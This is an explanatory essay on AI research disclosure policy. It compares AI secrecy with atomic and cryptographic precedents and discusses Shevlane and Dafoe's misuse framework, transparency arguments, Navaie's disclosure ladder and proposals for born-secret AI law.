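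## Which lessons carry over to AI safety

In June 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most powerful AI models to digital nuclear weapons, according to the Russian news report *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026). Three months later, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argued that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. AI resembles atomic physics in some ways and cryptography in others, so comparing one feature at a time is safer.

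| Feature | Atomic physics | Cryptography | AI | Is withholding easier to defend in AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and appeal | Voluntary in 1940; a statute with declassification from 1946 | Mostly voluntary, with publication as the norm | Mostly private rules with no end date | No |
| What a leak gives away | A design, but no plutonium or uranium-235 | The whole method | An idea or a finished model | Yes for model weights; unclear for ideas |
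| Who must not learn the secret | Germany, later the Soviet Union | Foreign agencies and criminals | Competitors, criminals and careless developers | Only against weaker groups |
| Can people protect themselves? | Hardly | Usually, by changing the cipher | Sometimes | Yes, where no fix exists |
| Does silence pay? | It cost scientists credit | It often suited manufacturers | It often suits the company | No |

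### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Under the Atomic Energy Act, officials often released information slowly, but Congress could change the rules and a judge could hear a challenge. An AI laboratory's private rules usually give outsiders no appeal and set no date for the secrecy to end, which makes withholding information harder to defend. The voluntary accord that President Trump announced with AI companies on 29 September 2026 promises independent external auditing, but Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective enforcement. Private rules do have advantages, because a company can quickly drop a bad one and nobody goes to prison for breaking them.

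Governments can also compel AI companies to restrict access. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic close access to its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Antipov reports that officials explained little and that critics called such restrictions de facto licensing. The order covered products, and Fable 5 was available again by 1 July.

A stolen bomb design was useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments could guard and count, but stolen model weights need no such material and are very easy to copy. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. This strengthens the case for guarding weights, since nobody can reverse a leak. The case for guarding ideas is mixed. A leaked idea matters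 more in AI than it did for the bomb, because the supply of training chips is the only other barrier, but an idea that someone can explain in a conversation is also harder to keep secret.

Szilard had one enemy in mind, but an AI company may have many capable rivals. Suppose each rival would need 24 months on average to find a withheld method, and is equally likely to find it in any month. If six rivals search independently, the first will find it after about four months on average. Secrecy therefore gains little time against leading laboratories. It can delay weaker groups for longer if every laboratory that finds the method also keeps it secret.

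A company can often correct a fault in a model that runs on its own computers, for instance by adding a filter, but it cannot correct copies that other people have downloaded. Some harms also have no good remedy. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that several companies added restrictions because they could not rule out their models helping novices to develop chemical or biological weapons. If publication gives defenders nothing they can use, withholding is easier to justify than it usually is in cryptography.

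Physicists who kept quiet in 1940 gave up credit, so outsiders had some reason to believe they were worried. An AI company that withholds a training method also keeps it from competitors, so its silence is poor evidence of danger. Herzog and colleagues observe that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. The company may judge the risk correctly, but it has a financial interest in that judgment, as NXP did when it tried to block research on its transit card. Outside checks therefore matter more for AI companies than they did for Breit's committee.

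### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Publishing research can help people misuse a technology and help others stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe break the comparison into factors. On the attackers' side, they consider:

- whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another;
- whether attackers would notice and understand the publication;
- whether the publication is enough by itself, or attackers would also need money, equipment and other skills;
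- whether attackers could turn knowledge about a defence into a better attack.

Defenders too may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Three further factors affect how much publication helps them:

- how many more people would work on a solution;
- whether an effective solution exists;
- how difficult and costly it is to get people to adopt it.

The case for publishing flaws is weaker for locks than for software. In 2003 Blaze, who had earlier found the weakness in Clipper's access field, showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks by hand.

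Suppose, as a rough model, that harm is proportional to the number of attackers who know of a weakness multiplied by the share of people still exposed to it. Suppose also that ten attackers already know of it and publication would raise that to 100. If a patch then protects 95% of people, publication halves the harm, from 10 × 1 = 10 to 100 × 0.05 = 5. If only 20% can protect themselves, the harm rises to 100 × 0.8 = 80. On these numbers, publication reduces harm only if it leaves fewer than 10% of people exposed.

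Shevlane and Dafoe think openness helps less in AI than in software security because AI can imitate people, which lets attackers exploit social habits that are hard to change. They mention criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. Treating a familiar voice as proof of identity is a useful habit, and a software patch can't change it.

Detection has limits too. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help people detect such text. When they filtered its articles through a detector, the ones that passed were harder to detect. Detecting fake voices might mean monitoring ordinary calls and wrongly flagging some.

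Shevlane and Dafoe also consider the argument that hostile governments could do the research themselves. That may be true of the most capable attackers, but many others have less talent and computing power. Defenders are often large technology companies that would probably make the same discoveries without help.

They conclude tentatively that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant share of cases. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so their framework alone is not enough to decide whether to publish. Their examples also date from a time when people worried mainly about fake text and voices. By 2026 AI models were finding flaws in software, and coordinated disclosure still makes sense for those flaws.

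A laboratory can also publish only part of its work. The main idea of a paper mostly helps strong groups that had not thought of it, working code helps weaker groups, and model weights help people who cannot afford to train the model themselves.

### The case for transparency

Hall and colleagues worry more that people will rely on systems whose weaknesses outsiders cannot see. They want developers to state what a system does and does not protect against. They want outsiders to be able to look for faults and report them without facing legal threats, although many AI companies' terms of service discourage this. Most people cannot understand the technology, and they cannot avoid it when, for example, a welfare office uses it to make decisions. Hall and colleagues therefore argue that society needs institutions people can trust to check it.

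The main example is anonymised data. Organisations published records with the names removed, including Netflix viewing histories, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Researchers then identified people from the records. Sceptics had raised doubts earlier, but organisations took the risk seriously only after seeing working attacks. This supports open scrutiny of safety claims. It also shows why a release needs care, because nobody could take the data back.

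Hall and colleagues accept that AI creates problems computer security did not have. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private. Publishing the measure used to judge a model also encourages developers to train for it. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests a partial answer, which is to publish how a test works but keep the individual questions secret and replace them regularly, like cryptographic keys.

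Hall and colleagues' answer to fears of misuse is less convincing. They point to tools such as encrypted messaging, which criminals use but which also protects dissidents and journalists. Instructions for making a pathogen don't protect anyone in that way. They themselves call the parallel limited, and say that security has no equivalent of the fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

### A training method and a safety claim

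Shevlane and Dafoe's argument applies best to knowledge that makes AI more capable, while Hall and colleagues' argument applies best to claims that a system is safe. Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that achieves the same results with a quarter of the computing power. Several leading laboratories might find it themselves, but most groups would not, and anyone with enough chips could use a clear description of it. Publishing the method would help defenders very little, because it does not help them stop a misused model. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors therefore favour withholding the details. Hall and colleagues' argument still favours letting outsiders test the finished model, which they can mostly do without knowing how the laboratory trained it.

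Even so, somebody outside the company should know that the method exists. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the ATOMIC Act, under which government laboratories would test advanced AI for nuclear risks. The bill sets the threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁶ training operations. With the new method, a model trained with only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would be as capable as one at the threshold. A large company might still come under the bill because of its spending, but a small one could escape it. Officials could lower the threshold without learning how the method works, and telling them privately that it exists would not encourage the company's rivals to look for it.

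Suppose a developer asks the public to trust that its model will not help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The model has passed 5,000 test requests without a failure. If the tests were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate is probably below 0.06%, because a model with that failure rate would pass all 5,000 tests only about 5% of the time (0.9994⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A million similar requests could still produce 600 failures. By the same reasoning, 50 tests without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

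Nobody can judge this claim without knowing how many tests the developer ran and how it chose them. Attackers would gain little from those facts. They might gain more from the exact wording of requests that nearly worked, so the developer could reasonably withhold that wording. In this case both papers' arguments support publishing most of the evidence, and refusing to publish it is much harder to defend than keeping a training method secret.

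### The disclosure ladder

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes rules that distinguish evidence from capability. Drug companies make a similar distinction when they publish their trial plans and the side effects they find, but not how they make the drug. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample was small and Navaie was the only assessor, but if a quarter of all alignment papers had such a check, a random sample of ten would include none of them only about 6% of the time.

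The proposal has four levels of disclosure:

- L0: researchers publish their code, tests and results, along with any data they can legally release.
- L1: they publish with dangerous details removed and record the reason.
- L2: they share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, who try to reproduce or break the result.
- L3: they announce that they are withholding something and why, and release it later, once the risk has fallen or protections exist.

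A committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would decide on each restriction. They would record who might misuse the material, how much harm that could do, whether a milder restriction would work, which level applies and when to reconsider. They would also sign a public log entry. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members had not served on the first.

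L1 resembles the editing of the Smyth Report. Soviet readers compared two editions of that report and learned from the deletions what mattered, so researchers should decide what to delete before the first release. Requiring them to record their reasons also seems wise, because officials cut a political warning from the Franck Report along with possible technical hints.

Clipper offers two precedents for L2. Cleared experts reviewed its cipher but persuaded few critics. Blaze's test of the hardware was convincing because others could check it. Vetted reviewers of AI systems will need freedom like Blaze's to choose what they test and to publish their conclusions, even if they have to leave out dangerous details.

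Google did something close to L3 when it announced its quantum attack but withheld the circuits, and the secret lasted 63 days. Announcing a withheld capability can attract rivals, so a confidential record with a regulator may be safer than a public log. Announcing a withheld safety test is less risky, since competitors learn little from knowing it exists.

The agreed delay before researchers published TETRA's ciphers is a good precedent for putting expiry dates on restrictions. The physicists of 1940 set no date, and their editor later had trouble finding out who could release the papers. Navaie requires a date or condition for reconsidering each restriction, but a committee could keep renewing the restriction. A stricter rule would end it automatically unless a new committee found a reason to continue.

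*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, an arrangement modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners could question decisions before anything went wrong, but their usefulness would depend on who appointed them, since experts with other loyalties may accept weaknesses like TETRA's short key. Under Navaie's rules, a company's own safety team can replace the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, though major safety claims still need a named external reviewer. If the company chooses that reviewer, it can pick someone who already agrees with it.

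### Born-secret law for AI research

Congress could also make secrecy compulsory. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which officials could classify dangerous AI research even if a private researcher had done it. Scher works at MIRI, which made its research private by default in 2018. Mark and Scher suggest that classifying nuclear research this way may have helped to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries and keep them from terrorists. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium could explain this equally well, and AI research has no ingredient as hard to obtain.

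Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat such a law as a prior restraint. Under the test from the Pentagon Papers case, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 it could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They also think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. A law restricting the release of finished models would therefore be easier to defend than one that stopped researchers from publishing papers.

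No agency currently has the power to classify AI research, and the Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorise decisions of such importance. Even with that authority, an agency could take up to 240 days to issue each new rule, not counting drafting, and AI research may have moved on by then. Mark and Scher describe a government review of up to 90 days, typically 30 to 60 days for public comment, and a second review of up to 90 days. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, but public comment also gives outsiders a chance to object to a bad rule.

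Enforcement would also be difficult. Researchers can share ideas and begin to test them on a personal computer. Even Top Secret military documents appeared in Discord chat rooms in 2023. Prosecutors often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence may reveal more secrets. An American law would not stop foreign laboratories from publishing the same method. Officials would also have to recognise dangerous ideas early, which MIRI thought might take years even for its own results.

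The Atomic Energy Act may already cover some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the answer together from public sources. If people can download the model, the weights themselves might be “born secret”, meaning classified from the moment they are created, because filters on the model's answers are very hard to enforce. They add that a company's own warnings about such risks could help show that it had reason to expect harm. If so, the law would discourage companies from being honest about what their models can do.

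Zhang and Henderson doubt that controlling information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models capable of reconstructing nuclear secrets. They suggest focusing on later steps towards a weapon, much as Phillips did when he called for better protection of plutonium.

The ATOMIC Act takes a narrower approach. It counts the generation of Restricted Data as an "AI nuclear incident", along with events such as losing control of nuclear material. According to KSL, an aide to one of its sponsors said the bill's purpose was research and that any limits on AI would be discussed later. Large developers would have to let government scientists test their models before public release, but they could still publish their research.
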